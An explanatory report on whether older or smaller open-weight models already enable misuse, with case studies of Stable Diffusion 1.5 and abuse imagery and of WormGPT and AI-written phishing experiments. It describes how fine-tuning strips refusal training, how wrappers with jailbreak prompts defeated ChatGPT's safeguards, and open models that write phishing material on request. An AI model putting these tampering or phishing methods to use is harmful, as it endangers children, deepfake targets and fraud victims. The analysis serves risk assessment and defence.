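# Whether hazardous capabilities already exist in older and smaller open models

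## Why an attacker might not need the newest model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers have none of these controls over downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that release is also irreversible. Copies on private machines stay in use even after a hosting site takes the model down.

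Most developers train their models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training happens during post-training, which follows the initial training on large text collections and also shapes a model's skills and reasoning. Refusal training affects when a model answers far more than what it knows, so anyone who holds the weights can undo it, usually by training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning). Disabling a downloaded model's safeguards in this way is called tampering, and it is not hard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best methods of safety training. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

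Tamper-resistant safeguards aim to make this harder. Some developers train the model against simulated tampering, while others filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Outside testers have generally broken tamper-resistant training within several hundred training steps, while filtering has withstood thousands in some domains. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Enough data and training will overcome any safeguard, so safeguards can realistically only make tampering inconvenient.

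Even if a new model's safeguards hold, an attacker can download an older or smaller model that has none. If that model is good enough for the job, the new model's safeguards protect nobody from that attacker.

### The condition

A defended model has safeguards against misuse that still hold, whether its developer hosts it or has built it to resist tampering. An undefended model is an open-weight model with no working safeguards, either because the developer added none or because they are easy to remove. The capability threshold for a misuse is the level of ability at which a model begins to help materially with it. Ability at the step where attackers get stuck matters more here than general ability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such abilities "bottleneck capabilities" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

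Now fix one misuse and call its threshold T. Let N be the new model's ability at the relevant task, and B(t) the ability of the best undefended model available on date t. A safeguard on the new model prevents the misuse on that date only if

B(t) < T ≤ N.

Suppose an attack requires capability T, the new model has capability N, and the best undefended model at time t has capability B(t). A safeguard on the new model can prevent the attack only if B(t) < T ≤ N. If N is below T, the new model would not have helped the attacker anyway. If B(t) has reached T, the attacker can use the undefended model instead. Even when the condition is met, the safeguard must also hold. Once somebody breaks it, the new model is undefended too, and B(t) rises to N.

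B never falls, because nobody can recall released weights. It can rise even without a new release, when people fine-tune an old model or give it a better harness (the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts). T, the ability that an attack requires, can change too. Better spam filters or faster software patching raise T, and if T rises back above B, the safeguard becomes useful again.

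An invented example with dates shows how little time may be at stake. A closed, defended model first reaches the threshold for some misuse in April. In August a developer releases a tamper-resistant open-weight model that also reaches it. In September an undefended model gets there. The lag, meaning the time from a closed model's reaching a level of ability to an open-weight model's reaching it, is four months. The exclusive window, the period in which only defended models are above the threshold, lasts five. The tamper-resistant safeguard accounts for the difference: it buys one month. Had the developer released the same model in May, the safeguard would have bought four months, and in October none. If someone strips the safeguard ten days after the August release, it buys ten days. (Real lags vary by measure; on prominent benchmarks Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year.)

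Help rarely arrives all at once, so the condition needs a graded version. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. Then

uplift prevented = uplift from the new model − uplift from the best undefended model,

with both measured from the same starting point. Say that 10 in 100 people manage some task with a search engine and textbooks, 25 with the best undefended model, and 40 with the new one. The new model's uplift over search is 30 points, but the undefended model already gives 15 of them to anyone who wants them. A working safeguard prevents the other 15. That remainder is the new model's marginal uplift, its advantage over the best alternative already available. A trial that compared the new model only with web search would credit the safeguard with twice what it does.

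The graded version also changes the conclusion about the August model. After September, the August model's safeguard no longer prevents the misuse, but it may still deny attackers some extra help if the August model is much better than the September one. How much extra help depends on whether uplift increases smoothly with ability or in steps.

### Compared with what?

The standard way to make this comparison in the literature is to assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this approach and divides it into six steps. The analyst names the threat, including the attacker and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the defences that exist without them; gathers evidence of the risk that open models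 add; considers how easily new defences could counter that added risk; and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they could not show on their own that open models had made anything worse.

Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers had long had other tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Their judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026.

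The comparison must include all these alternatives because leaving any of them out distorts the result. Without web search, a model gets credit for repeating what is on Wikipedia. Textbooks matter because they can supply knowledge that a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model with filtered training data that could still answer questions about biological threats when testers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. Human experts raise the baseline a lot for a state or wealthy group that can hire them but hardly at all for a loner who cannot, so the analyst has to specify the attacker first. Leaving out existing models overstates the value of a new safeguard, as in the example of the 30 points.

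The opposite mistake is to compare a new model only with existing models. If ten successive open releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the previous release, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though together they added 30 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of release policy a slippery slope, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines, which already differ between companies, can let the total risk rise undetected.

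There is also a moral objection. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* compares the reasoning to that of a careless virus laboratory that excuses itself by pointing to another careless laboratory, and concludes, "Marginal risk gives us baby steps towards catastrophe." Companies do reason somewhat like this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows marginal risk relative to competitors to count in favour of deployment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. Companies can also easily misjudge marginal risk because, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes, they can seldom judge a rival's model or its safeguards accurately.

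These are good objections to using marginal risk to justify a release, but not to using it as a measurement. The condition describes what one safeguard prevents, given what everyone else has released, and that is a question of fact regardless of what the developer ought to do. The answer depends heavily on other developers' decisions. In the invented example, if the developer behind the September release had also built a model that resisted tampering, the August safeguard would have delayed attackers by more than a month. A safeguard that prevents almost nothing alone may prevent a good deal as part of a common practice, provided that almost every developer follows it.

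### The case that new safeguards are pointless

The strongest argument against safeguarding new models is that B never falls. If undefended models can already support a misuse, an attacker whom the new model turns away loses only a few minutes. Kapoor and colleagues made this point about non-consensual sexual images, writing that "already-released models will continue to be misused" whatever safeguards future models have. Safeguards can also make the new model worse for legitimate users. Casper and colleagues found that training methods that withstand repeated tampering tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency, which doesn't affect an attacker using an older model.

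A second argument, made by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), concerns what a model can know about its user. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text is like that of any other email. The model never sees the malicious content behind the link, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. These defences work no matter which model wrote the message, including an older one.

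Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, chiefly sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anybody does with it. The case for building a safeguard into the model is clearest here. But new safeguards come late, because modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic imagery of this kind, according to Casper and colleagues.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also work to reduce the harm caused by a given level of spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", described in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* as the time between the first demonstration of a capability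 and wide access to it. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how much defenders accomplish during it.

The argument is correct where B has passed T and the new model offers the attacker nothing further, but it becomes unreliable when people generalise it beyond those cases.

How capable a model an attacker needs depends on the misuse. Any old model can write a persuasive email, but some tasks are beyond all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If that required a model close to the best of the day, as those companies feared, older models were no substitute. The effectiveness of a safeguard also depends on the misuse. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that data filtering works for whole fields of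 science and engineering, but poorly for simple tendencies such as toxicity. This is fortunate, because one would expect misuse in technical fields to require more capable models. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and some elsewhere, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose.

Better models are also more reliable, so they can cost less per success. Suppose an old model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in fifty tries, while a new one costs $3 and succeeds half the time. A success costs $50 with the old model and $6 with the new one. If a person must spend ten minutes checking each attempt, each success also takes more than eight hours of work with the old model and twenty minutes with the new one. A yes-or-no threshold for whether a model can do the task would treat the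 two alike. How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. A spammer can ignore failed attempts and run the old model more often. For an attacker whose failures waste scarce materials or attract the police, reliability may be most of a model's value.

Attackers can also use more than one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* shows that some attackers can combine a weak undefended model with a strong defended one, so testing each model alone understates the risk.

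### Older is not the same as smaller

A model's age and size affect the condition differently. Age matters because if a model from 2023 suffices for a misuse, no safeguard added since then could have kept that misuse out of reach. Size matters because it affects who can run the model. A small model here means one that runs on a single consumer graphics card or an ordinary computer. The largest open-weight models need serious hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. B therefore depends on the attacker. For someone with a laptop, B is the ability of the best undefended small model, which may be well below that of the best undefended model of any size.

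Size is a less reliable guide to a model's ability than it used to be. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe it as an imperfect but still usable proxy. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models they looked at, some were about 400 times larger than others, and much larger models are often more capable. But a recent small model can beat an old large one because post-training has improved and because distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives the small model skills it would not have picked up alone.

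Evidence about small models should include the models' release dates. If a small model from 2026 can do a job, people with modest hardware can do that job now. This doesn't show whether they could have done it in 2023 with a model of any size.

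## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sexual abuse imagery

In October 2022 the New York company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Runway built on work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and the London company Stability AI supplied the computing power. Offenders soon adopted the model. In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, 2023) reported that people were using open image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child-safety charity Thorn, reported that in late 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to abusing children, long after better image generators had appeared.

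People also misuse the model to make sexual images of identifiable adults without their consent. Thorn reports that realistic synthetic abuse images make it harder for investigators to find children who are in danger now, that offenders create new images of past victims, and that some turn innocent photographs of children into blackmail material.

### Why the old model was enough

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise that has been added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Version 1.5 has about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, January 2024) described the software for running and adapting such models as one-click tools for anyone with a laptop.

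Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that someone who runs an image generator at home can leave out its filters. Any lasting safeguard therefore had to limit what the model itself could draw. Version 1.5 could draw sexual content because its training images included plenty of it. They also included ordinary photographs of children. Image models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, and Thorn warns that this alone can enable a model to produce abuse imagery, even if its training data contained none.

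Users could also extend the model with small add-on files. Most of these come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a few extra ones. For a layer whose weights form a 1,000-by-1,000 table, or a million numbers, LoRA might train a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table and add their product to the original. The two smaller tables hold 16,000 numbers, less than 2% of the layer's total. The resulting file is easy to share and can enable the model to reproduce a painting style or one person's face. Training one for a face takes a small set of photographs and a short run on a home computer.

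According to Thorn, offenders mostly use versions of the model that hobbyists had already trained further on adult pornography, and some train them again on real abuse images. About 66% of the AI-generated abuse images that Thorn sampled from offender communities in June 2023 looked photorealistic, compared with 82.8% in a later sample. The most popular base model was still the same, so this further training may help explain the increase, though newer models may also have contributed. Photorealistic AI images made up only about 1% of the abuse files in those communities in both periods.

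### The filtered successor

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, about a month after version 1.5. Before training it, the company used a classifier to find and discard training images that looked sexual, so that the model would not learn to generate such images. A year later, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that the newer versions made harmful content much harder to create.

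The classifier had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained about distorted bodies as well as the missing nudity. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 that December. Many users stayed with 1.5 anyway, partly because add-on files made for one base model generally do not work with another. At the end of 2023, version 1.5 was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to a Stanford report that O'Brien and Hadero quote.

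The data filter worked, making the new model worse at what the filter targeted. It prevented little because an undefended older model above the threshold was already on people's computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero about the older model.

Thorn doubts that the same filter would have helped much if Runway had applied it to version 1.5. The hobbyists who added pornography to 1.5 could have added it to a cleaner model too, and Thorn expects that careful work by the original developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists were equally careful. Filtering also works poorly against simple tendencies such as toxicity. The same is probably true of nudity, because a model needs little training to learn it and examples are everywhere.

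### The abuse images in the training set

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned web images compiled by the German non-profit LAION. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, searched the index for known and suspected abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the four methods he combined. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, matches pictures to known abuse images by comparing fingerprints that survive resizing and small edits. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies. A nearest-neighbour search finds pictures that resemble those already found, and classifiers score how likely a picture is to be abusive. These last two methods can find images that are not yet in any database.

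The researchers did not view the abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search produced 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel had examined more than 32 million entries, about half of one per cent of the index, and that the study called the confirmed number likely "a significant undercount".

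In a passage of the study quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that these images probably influenced Stable Diffusion's output, but not necessarily drastically beyond what the model could produce by combining the concepts of sexual activity and children. Repeated copies of the same images were a further concern because they reinforce the likenesses of particular victims. If Thiel is right, removing every abuse image from the training set, though the decent thing to do, would still have left a model capable of the misuse.

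LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To clean it, LAION (2024) compared the index with more than 16 million fingerprints of images and links, most of them from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. It deleted 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says that it refutes talk of "many thousands". That claim is too strong, because the number bounds only material the partner organisations already knew about, and exact-match fingerprints would miss a resized picture. Still, LAION did a serious job. It now requires researchers to state their affiliation to get access, and it left tens of millions of other entries out of both versions of the new dataset as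 a precaution.

None of this affected anyone who already had Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a trained model no longer needs its training data.

### The model's hosting page

Thiel praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. On 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's release, Runway had removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models. Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still there.

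Harris and David Willner described the model's removal in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In the month before its removal, people and programs downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times, making it the most popular image generator on the site. Harris and Willner considered the removal a victory, but noted that Civitai, another large platform, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives.

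When Hawkins and colleagues wrote up their study a few months later, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 base model was back on Hugging Face, with over 3 million downloads a month. Download counts are a poor measure of users, because software often fetches the same file repeatedly. But a fall from 6 million to 3 million is a small effect for a removal, even if the removal caused all of it.

### Variants that imitate real people

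Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the names, tags, descriptions and download figures of open image model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face up to December 2024. They did not generate any images. They found 34,439 variants on Civitai that creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four in five of these variants were LoRA files. Some creators used the tag loosely, including for a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

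The researchers labelled by hand 15,349 variants of models from the Stable Diffusion family or from Flux, a newer open-weight family that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They judged that 2,083 of the variants were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

It is not known how many of these variants are used to make sexual images. Both sites restricted sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to hide that purpose. Of the celebrity variants, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude". The figure of 34,439 is best read as a count of tools for imitating people, many of which would work for sexual imagery. It excludes variants shared privately.

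Stable Diffusion was good enough to support a large trade in deepfakes, but people who make deepfakes evidently wanted something better when Flux came along. Among the labelled variants, 29% of those built on Flux imitated real people, against 7.3% of those built on Stable Diffusion. On Civitai, the Flux deepfake variants received about 722,000 downloads in roughly four months, while those for Stable Diffusion received 759,000 in about two years. An effective safeguard on Flux might have denied deepfake makers that improvement, but it would not have stopped them from making deepfakes. Nobody has measured how much additional harm the improvement did.

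### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation has tracked AI-generated abuse imagery since early 2023. Its first study covered one month of posts on one dark-web forum. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of the more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted there to be criminal, according to Harris and Willner. The later figures cover what the charity's staff find or receive in a year.

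| Period | Reports containing AI imagery | Still images | Videos | Images and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 (derived) | 13 | about 7,000 (derived) |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,512 | 3,440 | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | no figure | 6,310 | no figure | no figure |

The numbers of reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and those of videos from Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. The combined total for 2025 appears in Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which puts it 14% above the year before. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, almost all of them still images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the latest figures for still images.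 (The images and videos for 2025 fall 77 short of the total, presumably because the charity's releases count slightly differently.)

If the two years are comparable, the 14% rise in 2025 came entirely from videos, while the number of still images fell by about a third. Still images rose again in 2026, and within six months they exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 40%.

These picture counts do not identify the models that made the images. They also depend on where analysts look and what they recognise. Analysts used to spot AI images partly by an overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that this no longer worked reliably in 2025, so the counts may miss some of the most realistic AI images. The charity's staff dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, and the 491 reports with realistic AI imagery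 are equal to less than 0.2% of that total.

The case against open models in particular rests on other evidence. Thorn observed offenders' own communities and found that they favoured open models, though it gives no percentages. Casper and colleagues likewise rank modified open-weight models first. Bengio and colleagues write that the harm from AI-generated sexual imagery and fraud is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

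### Whether newer tools now do the damage

A sceptic could argue that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is obsolete and that newer tools drive the harm. This argument is strong for video, because version 1.5 makes still images and the IWF's count of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Analysts also placed 65% of these videos in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

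The Japan Times reported 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same months of 2024. The timing suggests that video tools became capable of producing this material later than image tools did. If so, safeguards on the video models of 2024 could have prevented some of it, because offenders could not have used an older model instead. The published counts don't show whether offenders used open-weight or hosted video models, so we can't tell from them whose safeguards were missing. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that many of the images and videos its analysts see come from state-of-the-art models, powerful hardware and workflows that take months to master, which suggests that their makers are not beginners running a 2022 model on a laptop.

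People can also make sexual abuse imagery with hosted services. In early January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised versions of photographs of women and, in some cases, children. They only had to type a request and didn't need a graphics card or add-on files. A hosted service with weak safeguards can therefore reach far more people than a model they must install. However, xAI could restrict the feature for everybody at once, which nobody can do with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it did so within weeks under pressure from regulators in several countries.

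A new service does not always use a new model. Harris and Willner cite the analysis firm Graphika, which in December 2023 found dozens of websites that "undress" people in uploaded photographs. Many ran on open image generators, probably including Stable Diffusion, so a customer may be using an old open-weight model without knowing it.

The objection therefore holds for video and for casual users who would never install anything. It is much weaker for still images made by committed offenders, who had a sufficient model in 2022 and were still using it two years later.

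### What can still be done

Nobody can delete the copies on private computers. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, so that they would remain available only in the darkest corners of the internet. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that platforms record a fingerprint of each harmful model file and block matches, as they already do with harmful pictures. This would stop plain re-uploads, but a small change to a model file produces a new fingerprint.

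Hosting rules have worked where platforms enforced them. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variant there designed to produce them. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. But the site also hosted more than 34,000 variants imitating supposed celebrities. At the time, its rules mostly governed sample pictures, so a creator could comply by advertising a model with non-explicit ones. Hugging Face had a stricter rule, which forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the labelled sample still included nearly 200 deepfake variants hosted there. Better enforcement looks feasible because a few accounts do much of the uploading, including one Civitai user who had posted 975 of the celebrity variants.

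As of October 2026, British criminal law prohibits adapting a model to make child abuse imagery and distributing such a model, with up to five years in prison for developing one, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian reporting. On that description, the law covers the adapted versions that offenders prefer but not a general image generator that somebody could adapt. The European Union is further behind: its legislators were still negotiating new criminal rules on AI abuse imagery in March 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). In October, the charity was again urging the EU to act, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

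Takedown duties apply to images regardless of which model made them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run notice-and-takedown procedures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. British children can report images through Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the helpline Childline. The service received 420 reports about images that the children believed to be fake or altered in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

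## WormGPT, phishing and scams written by small models

In March 2023 a Hack Forums user announced that a chatbot called WormGPT was in development, according to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*. It went on sale that summer as a version of ChatGPT for criminals. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) puts the price at €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year. The advertised uses included phishing and business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague and ask a company to pay them.

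The email security company SlashNext got access to WormGPT and reported, in a post that Security Affairs quotes, that it ran on GPT-J. GPT-J is an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2021 without refusal training. If SlashNext was right about the base model, no safeguard that a developer added in 2023 could have kept WormGPT off the market.

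It is much less clear how well WormGPT worked. SlashNext asked it for an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive", according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. That judgment rests on one email, and SlashNext sells protection against such emails. In *WormGPT*, Kelley (2023) announced the finding for SlashNext and ended by offering a demonstration of its product. Rival chatbots appeared from June 2023, but Trend Micro found it hard to tell real models from wrappers that passed requests to ChatGPT with a prompt meant to defeat its safeguards, so some buyers may have been defrauded.

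One of WormGPT's creators soon shut it down, but other sellers kept using the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that one newer WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral (TechRepublic, *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*). Both models are far more capable than GPT-J. Sellers may have chosen them because buyers had noticed the difference, or because they were just as easy to get.

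### Experiments with real recipients

The best-known experiment on AI-written phishing used hosted models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing, and divided them at random into four groups. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person.) In the first group, which received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. In the second, which received an email written by human experts, 54% did. The other two groups received personalized emails from a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look up each recipient on the web and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the message. In these groups, 54% clicked when the program worked alone and 56% when a person could correct its work.

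Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates could differ by 20 points even though both were measured at 54%. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the study compared personalized emails from a model with a generic one from people. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so the models are older than its date suggests.

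Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. Meta's models drew 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok drew 3 from 83, and DeepSeek and ChatGPT drew none. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025) explains that the test did not measure the chatbots' relative power to deceive. There were only nine different emails, so a chatbot's score depended heavily on what its one or two emails offered.

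*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest experiment and the most useful for judging small models. It targeted all 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's security training. Open-weight models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card, picked out personal details from web pages, compiled profiles of targets and wrote the emails. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand from the same kind of information, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a general email written by either a person or GPT-4o.

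| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by small open-weight models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| General, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| General, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent, not delivered.)

They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates what the small models achieved. The personal emails went only to people with information about themselves online, while most of the general emails went to people without any. Among people with such information, about 6% clicked on a general email, so personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. That is still a substantial effect, especially as the university had warned its staff to expect phishing.

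In early trials the small models struggled to produce well-structured emails, so the researchers fine-tuned the writing model on examples from GPT-4o. They therefore used a stronger hosted model in preparing the attack, but not in writing the personal emails.

### The same task for small and large models

None of these experiments sent out comparable emails from a small model and a frontier model. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) comes closest, but its emails were rated rather than tested by counting clicks. The researchers gave five models the same task of writing phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Three language models then judged each of the 17,916 emails on a list of yes-or-no questions, and no model judged its own emails. On a sample of 150 emails, their answers matched human annotators' about 98% of the time.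 The researchers put real phishing emails through the same process.

| Source of the emails | Persuasive | Natural language | Credible sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (hosted) | 99.7% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (hosted) | 97.5% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (hosted) | 98.6% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 7B (open-weight, small) | 96.3% | 100% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (open-weight, large) | 78.5% | 100% | 57.3% |
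| Real phishing emails | 32.7% | 51.0% | 15.4% |

Gemma 7B, the smallest model here, nearly matched GPT-4 on persuasiveness and fluency. It did much better on persuasiveness than Llama 3.3, which is about ten times its size. The hosted models were clearly better only at inventing a believable sender. Llama often signed its emails with vague nicknames that no institution would use.

GPT-4's real lead may be larger than three points, because yes-or-no ratings cannot separate a good email from an excellent one once nearly every email passes. The models could also decline to write when they had too little information, and they did so at very different rates, so the judges did not see the same set of targets for each model.

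Fraudsters may not even need to tamper with some open-weight models to get phishing material from them. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight such models offline with requests for this material. Some recognised up to 96% of such requests as phishing when asked to classify them, but still wrote the material when asked to. Compliance reached 98.5% for phone scams.

### Why a weak model is enough

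Only half of the real phishing emails in the last row of the ratings table read like natural language, yet criminals used them anyway, which is the best clue to why the threshold is so low. Good text helps, but a scam also needs a list of targets, a way past spam filters, a convincing story about what to do next, and a payment that the victim's bank will let through. Heiding and Lermen interviewed an 85-year-old retired physician who had clicked on one of their emails. He had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

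The choice of model also makes little difference to the cost. Czybik and colleagues spent less than 3 cents per personal email with their local models, and Heiding and colleagues spent about 4 cents with hosted ones in 2024. Researching a target and writing to them by hand took 34 minutes, so any adequate model provides nearly all the savings.

As an invented example of how these costs combine, suppose a fraudster sends a million messages. Writing them costs $50 in electricity with a small model at home, or $3,000 with a hosted one. Sending them costs $10,000 either way, and one in ten gets past the filters. Suppose also that the hosted model writes better, so 5% of its readers click, compared with 4% for the small model. Of those who click, 2% lose money, at an average of $250 each.

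| | Small local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and sending | $10,050 | $13,000 |
| Messages that reach a reader | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clicks | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Victims | 80 | 100 |
| Takings | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Profit | $9,950 | $12,000 |

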